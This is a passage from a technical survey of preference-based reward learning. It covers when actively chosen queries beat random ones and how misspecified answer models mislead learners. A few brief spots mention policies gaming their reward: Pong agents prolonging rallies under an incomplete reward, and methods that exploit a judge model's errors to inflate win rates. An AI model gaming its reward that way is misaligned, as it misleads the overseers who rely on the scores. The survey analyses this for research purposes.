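A question that is worthless in one environment may be valuable in another. Suppose somebody moves a wall, and the robot now has to choose between the cherry, still worth 0 or 100, and a meal worth 5. Without asking, it should take the cherry, for an expected return of 50. With a reliable answer it would get 52.5 on average, so the question that was worthless before is now worth 2.5. A robot that skipped the question earlier now has to go back to the person to ask it.

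Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL finds a good policy for one environment and that the resulting reward model may be too coarse for others. They suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead. If the robot expects to face the second layout 10% of the time and the original one otherwise, the question about the cherry is worth 0.25 on average and the one about the strange fruit 1.35. The robot should still ask about the strange fruit first, but it would no longer ignore the cherry.

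Ellis and colleagues offer a practical version of this for cases where the designer can supply examples of behaviour from the new domain. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead describes a program that proposes new environments to a designer, picking those in which the designer's choice of reward function should reveal most about the true one. To specify a reward for the layout with the moved wall, a designer would have to decide how much the cherry is worth.

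The case for learning the whole reward function is stronger when nobody can say where the robot will work. Lazzati and Metelli allow for this by letting the loss be a distance between reward functions, which makes an accurate reward function the goal. The number of queries then grows with everything the person might care about, including many things that will never affect a decision.

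## Do chosen queries beat random ones in practice?

In small simulations where the learner's answer model is correct, well-chosen queries usually beat random ones. Deep learning makes selection harder because the learner can't calculate the exact uncertainty in a neural network's reward estimates. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from different random weights or train on different samples of the answers. If their predictions differ about which of two options a person would prefer, the learner gives that pair priority as a query. Since 2017, researchers have compared this and other selection rules with random choice, and the results conflict.

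### The first test

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models. To choose queries, they drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as they would use and kept the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. The variance is high if the models predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a person prefers the first clip, and zero if all three predict 50%.

Christiano and colleagues removed one component of their system at a time, and in one version chose the queries at random. A simulated respondent always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Each robotics task had five runs and each Atari game had three. Choosing queries by disagreement helped on some tasks, made little difference on others, and made performance worse on some. They called their rule a crude approximation and thought the value of information would be a better criterion. With so few runs, some of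 the differences between tasks may also be due to chance.

The timing of the queries had a clearer effect. When all the queries came at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies. Queries about random clips of the current policy's behaviour prevent much of this. An experiment that compares chosen queries about current behaviour with a fixed set of old answers therefore measures the effects of selection and timing together.

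### Seven possible causes

Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, looked for the cause of the mixed results. Most of the experiments used CartPole, a simple task in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Five reward models formed the ensemble, and the respondent was again simulated. In a first experiment with 40 runs, choosing queries by expected information gain was not significantly better than choosing at random. Clarke then tested seven hypotheses:

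| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps training an old reward model instead of starting afresh | CartPole with and without a fresh start after new answers | A fresh start helped chosen and random queries alike |
| Batches are too large | Ten queries at a time, or one | Information gain needed fewer answers with one at a time |
| The selection rule is wrong | Four rules | None significantly better than random |
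| The method of estimating uncertainty is wrong | An ensemble, or one network with parts randomly switched off | Neither significantly better than random |
| The uncertainty estimates are poor | 50 copies of one pair added to a pool of 50 | Random choice got much worse; information gain did not |
| The reward is too easy to learn | CartPole, and a grid with only a goal | No gain from choosing |
| Too few clips are informative | A grid with a goal and a lava square | A gain from choosing, but the question stayed open for harder tasks |

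The test with copies is fairly easy because the ensemble only has to recognise pairs it has already learned from, whereas in ordinary use it has to rank pairs it has never seen. Clarke also found a sign that the estimates were unreliable. The average estimated information should have been lower in the pool full of copies, but it was 0.16 there and 0.06 in the ordinary pool.

The sixth hypothesis explains CartPole best. About 30 answers were enough to solve the task, but Clarke expected the ensemble's uncertainty to be unreliable until it had about 50, so the learner would have solved the task before it could choose queries well.

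The two four-by-four grids support this explanation, although the evidence is thin. In the easy grid, 17% of a random agent's clips reached the goal, so two random clips had different rewards 28% of the time. In the single run on that grid, chosen queries did no better than random ones. In the grid with lava, about 95% of clips earned nothing, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. Two random clips had different rewards only about 10% of the time, and a pair included a clip that reached the goal only 2% of the time. Over three runs on this grid, choosing one query at a time by information gain or by disagreement needed fewer answers than random choice. Choosing ten at a time reduced the advantage.

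If good behaviour is rarer still, it may never appear in the pairs the learner chooses from. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of clips, so 1,000 clips form 499,500 pairs and 10,000 clips form about 50 million. Scoring them all soon becomes impractical, which is why Christiano and colleagues scored only ten pairs for each query they needed. At that rate, a learner that needs five queries would draw 50 pairs. The chance that at least one of those pairs includes a clip that reaches the goal is 63% if 1% of all clips reach it, and 10% if 0.1% do. Clarke suggests comparing every clip with one reference clip, which would need only one score per clip, or training the agent to produce informative behaviour.

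Clarke also points out that measuring disagreement about a single pair leaves out the other preferences the robot could infer by transitivity. Suppose the person has already said they prefer the apple to the corn. If they also prefer the corn to the pear, the robot can infer that they prefer the apple to the pear. A question about two unrelated foods, such as a cherry and a plum, could not support this extra inference.

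The robot gets the bonus only if the corn beats the pear. If every order of the foods was equally likely at the start, the chance of that is one in three, because the corn has already lost once. Asking about the corn and the pear therefore settles 1.33 comparisons on average, compared with 1 for the cherry and the plum. But the answer is easier to predict, so it provides 0.92 bits of information about the order of the foods instead of 1. The robot should ask about the corn and the pear if the choice between the apple and the pear matters, and probably not if it only wants information about the whole ranking.

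### Ensembles built from one language model

Language models gave researchers a stronger reason to reduce the number of human answers they use. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They tested whether choosing comparisons with an ensemble could reduce the number needed, using human comparisons that other researchers had already collected. The training set had about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the learner could receive the answers to 4,096 of them. For each choice, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one it estimated to be most informative.

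Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing comparisons, using an ensemble of reward models. Each model was a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer. One rule picked the comparison whose answer was hardest to predict, another picked the one on which the models' predictions differed most, and the third was a form of Thompson sampling. Over five runs, no rule produced a reward model that predicted held-out human choices significantly better than one trained on random comparisons.

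To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the data and used it as a simulated respondent, so they knew the true probability of every answer. This let them check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 reward models and at best 0.36 with 42. By their estimate, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

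The ensemble's predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. But information gain also requires the ensemble to separate uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to human inconsistency, and good calibration doesn't show that it can.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the reward models were too similar because they all started from the same language model. Fine-tuning needs fewer answers because it keeps each model close to that starting point, but the models may then share its mistakes. This explanation is plausible but not fully established. If all the comparisons were about equally informative, even perfect uncertainty estimates wouldn't have helped. The learner also could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, and newly written pairs might have been more informative.

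Results on simulated robots were more favourable. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used recorded behaviour from HalfCheetah to compare choosing queries by ensemble disagreement with choosing them at random. With 50 initial queries and ten more per round, disagreement scored 41.6 and random choice 34.2. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial queries, which were probably too few to train a useful ensemble, and with 100, which were probably enough to learn the reward without selection. This fits Clarke's explanation, and selection may help only between those two stages.

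### A tenfold gain, but compared with what?

Some recent work on preference data draws on the long statistical tradition of designing experiments to be as informative as possible. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose comparisons, and sometimes annotators too, to increase the Fisher information about the reward model's weights. They caution that these methods often approximate the reward model by a simpler function near the current estimate, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of answers that adapts to the problem's difficulty. Its simpler, greedy algorithm consistently improved on existing methods, both in reward model accuracy and when the reward model picked the best of several replies.

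The largest claim comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*) fine-tuned a language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices. The choices came from a simulated respondent, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 replies. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the main reward model predicted the answer for every pair of replies, and the system asked about the pair whose predictions had the highest variance.

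One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of replies with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Picking two of the 16 replies at random will often produce a pair like the first, and a label for that pair adds very little information for training the reward model.

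With fewer than 20,000 chosen queries, the system matched the win rate that standard training reached with 200,000 random ones, but this tenfold gain also includes the effects of two other changes. The system kept collecting answers about the current policy's replies during training, while the standard version collected all its answers about the original model's replies before training the policy. The system also added a small positive amount to every training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing late in training.

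The fair comparison is with the same online system asking about two random replies out of the 16. That system also did much better than standard training, and choosing the queries improved it further. Asghari and colleagues gave the system that chose its queries a more complex final layer, but they report that this layer didn't help the other systems, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Their experiment is good evidence that choosing queries can help a large language model, though by less than the headline figure.

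They also project a thousandfold gain at a million answers. To get this figure, they extend the curve for standard training from 200,000 answers, where the data end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many.

### When the most uncertain pair is a bad example

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, March 2026) compared nine methods of choosing pairs of replies to compare. Thirty language models of very different sizes answered each prompt, the selection method picked two of the replies, and another language model judged them. An ensemble estimated each reply's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. Melikidze and colleagues then used each method's judged pairs both to train a reward model and to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model directly with DPO.

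The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The fine-tuned model's score is an average over four benchmarks, for mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in this average, and 0.02 in the reward model score, as significant.

| How the system chose the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
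| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two replies that might be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

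For fine-tuning, asking about the most uncertain pairs worked clearly worse than choosing pairs at random, while looking for pairs with a large difference in quality worked much better. With this second kind of rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

In DPO, each pair is a training example as well as a question, because the policy learns to produce the preferred reply and avoid the rejected one. Two replies of nearly equal quality may be worth asking about but still make a poor training example. The method in the last row uses no questions and assumes that the large model's reply is better, yet it gave the best fine-tuned model. Most of the gain in fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the contrast between the replies, not from the answers to questions.

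The reward model results are a better test of the questions. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons worked slightly better than choosing at random, but the improvement was just short of statistical significance. Choosing the comparisons with the largest plausible difference worked clearly better than random. The fixed pair of Qwen models did by far the worst, probably because its comparisons were too uniform.

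Some of the fine-tuning gains may not carry over to other measures. More than four fifths of the best-against-worst rule's advantage over random choice came from the chat and truthfulness benchmarks. The gap was smaller with two other training methods because random pairs did well when there were enough of them, although rules that favored large differences needed fewer pairs to do as well. The system also needed replies from 30 models for every prompt, so it saves money only if judging replies costs much more than generating them.

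### A negative result with one selection rule

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Random Is Hard to Beat*) reported almost no benefit from choosing queries. They used DPO to fine-tune four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on replies from the current policy. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and the judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to models in the GPT-5 family.

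Their rule first selected the prompts on which the policy's replies were least predictable. It then chose, from the replies to those prompts, the pairs with the largest difference in *implicit reward*, which measures how much more likely a reply is under the trained model than under the original. Selection took about 20 times as long per round as random choice and did not consistently raise the win rate. With the Skywork reward model as judge, for example, models trained with either method won about 50% to 60% of comparisons with the original model.

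Two features of their setup may explain why Melikidze and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from large predicted differences. Their replies came from thirty models of different sizes and so were far apart in quality, while several replies from one small model may all be similar. They also trained a separate ensemble on the answers to make the predictions. An implicit reward, however, is zero for every reply at the start, because the policy is still identical to the original model, so the rule can't rank the pairs at that point.

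In both studies, uncertainty alone was a poor way to choose DPO data. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result is weak evidence about an ensemble that queries pairs for a separate reward model, as in the system of Asghari and colleagues. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently.

Choosing queries did have one benefit that the win rate doesn't measure. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random queries led to an average loss of 9.6 points on general benchmarks when one safety model was the judge, and 12.4 points with the weak reward model. With chosen queries, the average changed by less than half a point in both cases. The losses from random queries had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points between runs, so a few runs probably lost many points while others lost little. The difference between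 random and chosen queries was much smaller for the stronger models.

### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

Later work in 2026 also found gains, but they were smaller or had several possible causes. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from respondents with conflicting preferences, compared random clips with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Selection gave a modest improvement, and random choice achieved most of the possible return. Clip length mattered significantly more. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips more helpful per question, though less helpful per frame. A developer with a limited number of questions might therefore do better to lengthen the clips before building an ensemble.

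*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts need an answer from the respondent. The policy writes 20 replies to a prompt, and each reward model votes for the one it scores highest. The system sends a pair of replies to the respondent if the votes are split, and has the ensemble label a pair if they mostly agree. It also discards pairs that the reward models, on average, rate as close to even, because these are likely to remain ambiguous whatever the system learns.

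For two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO gave higher win rates than ordinary online DPO with the same number of queries, over three runs each. An 8-billion-parameter model had only one run. But online DPO learns only from real answers, while AERO also trains its policy on pairs its ensemble labelled, so it gets more training data from the same number of queries. It also filters that data. SEA, the closest earlier method, also selects replies with an ensemble. AERO's advantage over SEA is smaller, and is probably a better guide to how much the choice of prompts contributes.

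### Why do some experiments find a gain and others none?

Poor uncertainty estimates are a good explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, but they don't explain all the failures. Melikidze and colleagues used the same ensemble design for several selection rules. Selecting for large differences beat random choice, but selecting for uncertainty did not, so for fine-tuning the main problem was what the rule selected for. An ensemble can also be useful when its networks share one language model. The 100 networks in Asghari and colleagues' system all shared one, but each also had a fixed random component that kept its predictions different from the others'. That may have given better estimates than Gleave and Irving's ensemble, although nobody has compared the two on the same data.

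Redundant batches clearly hurt in Clarke's experiments. If the robot picks the ten most uncertain pairs at once, they may all be versions of the same question. But on CartPole, choosing one query at a time still gave no gain, so redundancy can't be the only cause. Redundancy may be less of a problem for language models when each query in a batch comes from a different prompt, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiments.

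Oh and colleagues attribute their null result partly to *strong pretrained priors*, meaning that a language model has already learned so much that it needs little further steering. Pretraining alone doesn't rule out a gain, since Asghari and colleagues found one with a larger pretrained model. There was also no gain on CartPole, where nothing was pretrained. Both null results may still have occurred because a few random answers were already enough, so choosing queries could do little to reduce the number needed.

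The other part of their explanation is that the candidate pool is rich, so almost any pair of the current policy's replies is useful. This fits Clarke's grids, where selection helped only when informative pairs were rare. But the pool of 30 models was even richer, and the choice of pair still made a large difference. The benefit of selection probably depends on how much the candidate pairs differ in usefulness. Selection can't help much if nearly all pairs are equally useful, or if the pool contains no useful pair.

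The choice of metric can hide a benefit of choosing queries, as it did with Gemma-2B, or exaggerate one. In several of these experiments, the same model labeled the queries and scored the final policy. When Oh and colleagues used their weak reward model for both, win rates often exceeded 90%, while accuracy on general benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 points. A method that exploits the scoring model's errors sooner would look more efficient on such a test.

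The experiments suggest that choosing queries is most likely to help when the reward takes many answers to learn, useful pairs are uncommon but present in the pool, and the ensemble has enough data to recognise them. It also helps to train a separate reward model, so that the system can ask about uncertain pairs without using them as its main training examples. Asghari and colleagues did this by also training the policy on the replies with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. No experiment has varied all these conditions, so their relative importance is uncertain.

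*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes comparing high-disagreement prompts with a random set of the same size from the same pool, and with control sets that have similar lengths and similar initial rewards. Prompts that cause disagreement may be longer or harder, so without the additional controls, a gain might come from training on long replies or difficult prompts, which a developer could select without an ensemble. The pilot used only the random control.

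Whether choosing queries is worthwhile depends on the price of an answer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about \$25 in computing, and that 5,000 answers cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of answers would have saved about \$18, and the extra computing needed to choose the queries could easily have cost that much.

Choosing queries can help more when answers are expensive, but the evidence is weakest for human answers, which usually cost the most. The large gains with language models in 2026 all came from experiments where models answered in place of people, and the respondent in Asghari and colleagues' study followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Gleave and Irving used recorded human answers and found no gain. The small robotics user study compared information gain with volume removal, not with random questions.

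## What happens when the assumed link between reward and answers is wrong?

Every reward learning method has to assume a link between the reward and people's answers. This assumed link, or answer model, is *misspecified* when it doesn't match how people actually answer. According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, some misspecification is unavoidable.

Regression needs weaker assumptions than reward learning does. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 1 gram too low nine times out of ten and 9 grams too high the tenth time. These errors don't follow a bell curve, but they average zero, so the mean of 10,000 readings will usually be within 0.06 grams of the true weight. Least squares recovers the average label for each input, whatever the shape of the noise. We can also check the estimate against new readings. If the scale always read 5 grams too high, new readings from it would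 not reveal the error. Weighing a standard weight would, but rewards have no equivalent standard.

Held-out comparisons measure only how well a reward model predicts answers, so no number of them would expose a consistent bias in the answers themselves. Suppose a person would, on reflection, value the apple at 3 and the corn at 2. But corn is more familiar, so they always choose as if it were worth 1.5 more. Their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 3 for the apple and 3.5 for the corn. The learner correctly predicts that they will choose the apple 38% of the time, and the robot brings the corn, for a regret of 1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that the scores can absorb a consistent bias towards familiar formats or concise answers in the same way.

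### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of people value the apple at 1 and the corn at 0, and the other 40% value the apple at 0 and the corn at 10. Everyone always picks the food they value more, so the apple wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the corn's. But the corn's mean value is 4 and the apple's is 0.6. If the same people rated the foods numerically, least squares would recover both means.

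Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Here the hidden context is the respondent's identity, but it could also be their mood or the instructions they were following.

They prove that if the learner queries all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. This is because maximizing the likelihood makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the options in the same order as their average win rates.

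The Borda count depends on which other options are available. Add a pear, which the first group values at −1 and the second at 5:

| | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Mean value | Average share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Corn | 0 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| Pear | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | 20% |

The corn now ranks first, with a fitted lead of 0.31 over the apple, although nobody has changed their mind about either food. The corn gains because everyone prefers it to the pear. People may also have a reason to answer dishonestly. If the 60% claimed to prefer the pear to the corn, the corn's average share would fall to 40% and the apple would rank first.

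Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry ranking generally matches the ranking by mean value when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, as tiredness might. In other cases the two rankings can differ, and no algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons alone.

That doesn't make the mean value the right target. To average people's values, someone has to decide that a 10 from one person counts for ten times as much as a 1 from another. If we divided the second group's values by 20, the corn's mean would fall to 0.2 and the apple would come first. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns to say little about grants for low-income students because most of its users are well off. The average seems preferable in that case, but they also warn that catering to the people with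 the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers have to choose how to combine people's preferences, and those who fit a standard Bradley-Terry model may make that choice without realizing it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each option. They tested it on the HH-RLHF dataset, which mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply to the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging replies by the low end of their estimated distributions reduced this to 20% in one version and 13% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from using the low end, since the same models did worse than the standard one when they used average scores. Pairwise answers alone don't identify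 the spread of each distribution, so the estimated spreads should be interpreted carefully.

### A close choice or a hidden difference?

One person's answers can also mislead a learner if that person notices some differences more easily than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* writes the log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j),$$

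where $R$ is the reward the person would assign on reflection. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much of the difference they notice, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option. In the Bradley-Terry model, the multiplier is the same for every pair and the default is zero.

An even split of answers can mean that two options are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to see. The second possibility matters more for safety, since a fluent but subtly misleading reply may get as many votes as an accurate one, and a standard learner would then treat the two as equally good.

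The paper's proof that comparisons can't separate these explanations takes one line. Choose any rewards $v$ and any multipliers $\beta_{ij}$, and set

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j).$$

A model that assumes the wrong link can still predict the observed answers exactly. Suppose a person chooses an apple over corn 60% of the time, so the log-odds are about 0.4. The apple could be better by 0.4, if the person pays full attention and has no default. It could be better by 4, if they notice only a tenth of the difference. It could even be worse by 1, if a default towards the apple adds 1.4 to the log-odds. Ruling out defaults would show which food is better, but not by how much. A prior can favour one of these explanations, but collecting more answers or using a larger neural network can't show which is right.

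Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the person chooses the better option in each pair most of the time. The paper gives an example with three options, which we can apply to the robot's foods by making the apple worth 3, the corn 2 and the cherry 1. Suppose the person chooses the apple over the corn 60% of the time, the apple over the cherry 60%, and the corn over the cherry 88%, because they compare corn with cherries more carefully than apples with cherries. In log-odds, these figures are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the first and third should add up to the second, but they add up to 2.4, so no set of rewards fits all three. If the learner asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards wrongly put the corn 0.12 ahead of the apple.

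The paper looks for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from different language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could explain it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% ($p = 0.008$). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and became weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). The votes also pool many people and prompts, so hidden context, rather than uneven attention, could have caused the cycles. A small misfit doesn't guarantee accurate rewards either, since a consistent bias towards one option causes no misfit.

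Low attention also makes answers much less informative, even if the learner knows the multiplier. Suppose one of two options has a reward 1 higher than the other. To identify the better option with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 4 answers if $\beta = 1$ and at least 324 if $\beta = 0.1$.

As a remedy, the paper proposes collecting evidence about how people reached their answers, such as response times, and helping them examine the comparisons that matter most. It tests response times on data from 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gaps. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about the size of the gap. Response time gave 0.035 bits about the size. People took 1.4 seconds on average for the largest gap and 2.2 seconds for ties.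 This shows that response times can add information, but judging angles isn't the same as judging values. A quick answer might come from an obvious difference or from a respondent who didn't look closely.

### Asking twice, or letting people decline

Two easier changes to the questions can show what kind of disagreement produced a divided vote. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate three quantities: the average preference, the persistent disagreement between people, and the share of answers that favor neither option. They assume that people with no strict preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose. Under this assumption, anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference.

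Three different populations would all give the apple 60% of the vote:

| Population | Two people disagree | The same person changes their answer | People who decline, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike and chooses the apple 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose the apple, 40% always the corn | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose the apple, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

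Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance between people in their average answer $m$, with the apple coded as $+1$ and the corn as $-1$. If two answers from the same person are independent given that person's tastes, the average product of the two is $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, and subtracting the square of the overall average gives $\tau$. This also equals twice the gap between the first two columns of percentages. In the second population, $\tau$ is 0.96.

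A learner can identify this quantity by repeating questions and the third by letting respondents decline to answer, and it needs both methods to identify all three. It makes sense for a developer to average more answers for the first population, personalise for the second, and ask further questions or abstain for the third.

Neither change reveals how strongly people feel, so the learner still wouldn't know that the corn lovers value the corn at 10. It also couldn't distinguish a persistent bias towards corn from a real preference for it. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make temporary preferences look stable.

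Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their theorems. With 512 ordinary answers per question and at most 64 of each additional kind, the combination reliably identified the right response. Their guarantee requires far more data, about 15,000 repeated pairs for a single question when every quantity is at least 0.1 from the decision threshold and the chance of error is 5%. Language model developers usually have only a few answers to each question, so they would have to assume that similar questions produce similar kinds of disagreement.

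### When the learner misreads the situation

The link can also fail if the learner is wrong about what the respondent was judging. Suppose a ripe apple is worth 4 and an unripe one 0, and half of all red apples are ripe. The robot can't see ripeness and believes that 80% of red apples are ripe. A person who knows the true odds values a red apple at 2 on average and chooses it over an empty plate 88% of the time. From these answers, the robot solves $0.8\,r = 2$ and concludes that a ripe apple is worth 2.5. If it later chooses between an apple it knows is ripe and corn worth 3, it will wrongly bring the corn. More comparisons would only make it more confident in the value of 2.5.

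Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound this kind of error. Their learner estimates hidden states from its observations, using an imperfect model of how the world works, and then fits a Bradley-Terry model. If $n$ is the number of comparisons and $e$ limits the average error in its beliefs about hidden states, the bound on the error in the reward's weights has the form

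$$\frac{a}{\sqrt n} + \frac{b\,e}{\sqrt\zeta} + c\,\sqrt{\zeta},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the problem and $\zeta$ is a regularisation constant. With their choice of $\zeta$, the last two terms are roughly proportional to $\sqrt e$ when $e$ is small. Additional comparisons reduce the first term but do not directly reduce the other two, so beyond a certain point the learner needs a better model of the world instead.

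This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an error must remain, although one does remain in the ripe apple example. The analysis also assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the environment mixes enough for old errors in the learner's beliefs to fade. Regression has a similar problem when the inputs contain measurement errors.

### Small errors about behaviour

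Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the learned reward. Skalse suggested giving up on inverse reinforcement learning if small errors can have this effect. The paper calls a model robust if a learner that uses it on another kind of behaviour still learns a reward function within a given distance of the true one. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

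Some errors are harmless. If people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern but the learner has the wrong value for their overall reliability, it learns the right reward function up to scale, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. An error in the discount factor is much more serious. Suppose a person can pay 100 now to get 112 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deal is worth

$$0.9 \times 112 - 100 = 0.8,$$

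so they tend to accept. A learner that knows the price and assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer from the same behaviour that the later reward is about 110.8. At the person's actual discount factor, that makes the deal worth −0.3, so a robot using the learned reward with the correct factor would turn it down. With larger sums that nearly cancel, an even smaller error in the discount factor would be enough.

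Skalse and Abate prove that this holds generally. For any model of behaviour that is unaffected by potential shaping, as the standard ones are, an error in the discount factor, however small, can result in a distance of 0.5 or more, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated. They prove the same for errors about how actions affect the environment, because of redistribution over next states.

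Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred ranking. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry formula chooses the apple over the corn 50.25% of the time if the apple is 0.01 better, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 worse. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore be enough to reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour can rule out such reversals if the learner considers all reward functions of a given size.

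These theorems cover the worst case over a very broad set of reward functions, so typical errors could be much smaller. In the last example, a robot that brought the wrong food would lose only 0.01. But the distance doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, and nearly even choices might come from poor attention rather than low stakes. A learner could exclude the problematic reward functions in advance, but might exclude the true one as well. Skalse and Abate recommend using the method cautiously, examining the learned rewards, and perhaps combining behaviour with other data.

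### The choice of queries changes the limit

In regression with a separate estimate for each food, extra ratings of the corn don't move the estimate for the apple. A misspecified Bradley-Terry fit has to compromise between inconsistent answers, and the pairs that the learner asks about most often get the most weight. Take the person who compares apples with cherries carelessly. Their answers always follow the same probabilities, but with unlimited data the learner would reach these estimates:

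| Pairs the learner asks about | Estimated lead of the apple over the corn |
|---|---|
| Apple and corn only | +0.40 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.12 |
| Apple and cherry, corn and cherry | −1.60 |

The true lead is 1. The last row could result from comparing every option with one reference option, which Clarke suggested as a way to save computation. After 1,000 answers to each of the two questions, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.12, so the learner is extremely confident that the corn is better. It predicts that the person would choose the corn over the apple 83% of the time, but the person would actually do so 40% of the time. The learner's expected information gain from asking the person to choose between the two directly is only about 0.001 bits. A learner that stops when it expects too little information from further questions would therefore stop before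 asking for this direct comparison, which is the only question that could correct its error.

Selecting queries can also help. A learner that concentrated on the closest pair would mostly query the apple and the corn, and would rank the apple first. But in the population with the pear, the same rule would also rank the apple first, even though the corn has a much higher mean value. Whether a selection rule improves the result depends on how the answer model is wrong, which is unknown to the learner.

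The standard theory of active learning offers few guarantees when the assumed link is wrong. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, for example, allows several answer curves, but assumes that some true parameter reproduces people's answers under the curve the learner uses. Choosing different queries can't fix poor attention either, unless it makes people look at them more carefully.

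Regression has the same problem when the learner fits the wrong kind of function. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) tests active learning on data from a cubic curve that the learner's model can't fit. A rule that gave much more weight to informative inputs than to representative ones did worse than random selection. Giving more weight to inputs that represent the whole population kept performance stable. For a robot, that would mean asking some questions about ordinary foods even when its model predicts that the answers will add little information.

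### Can the learner protect itself?

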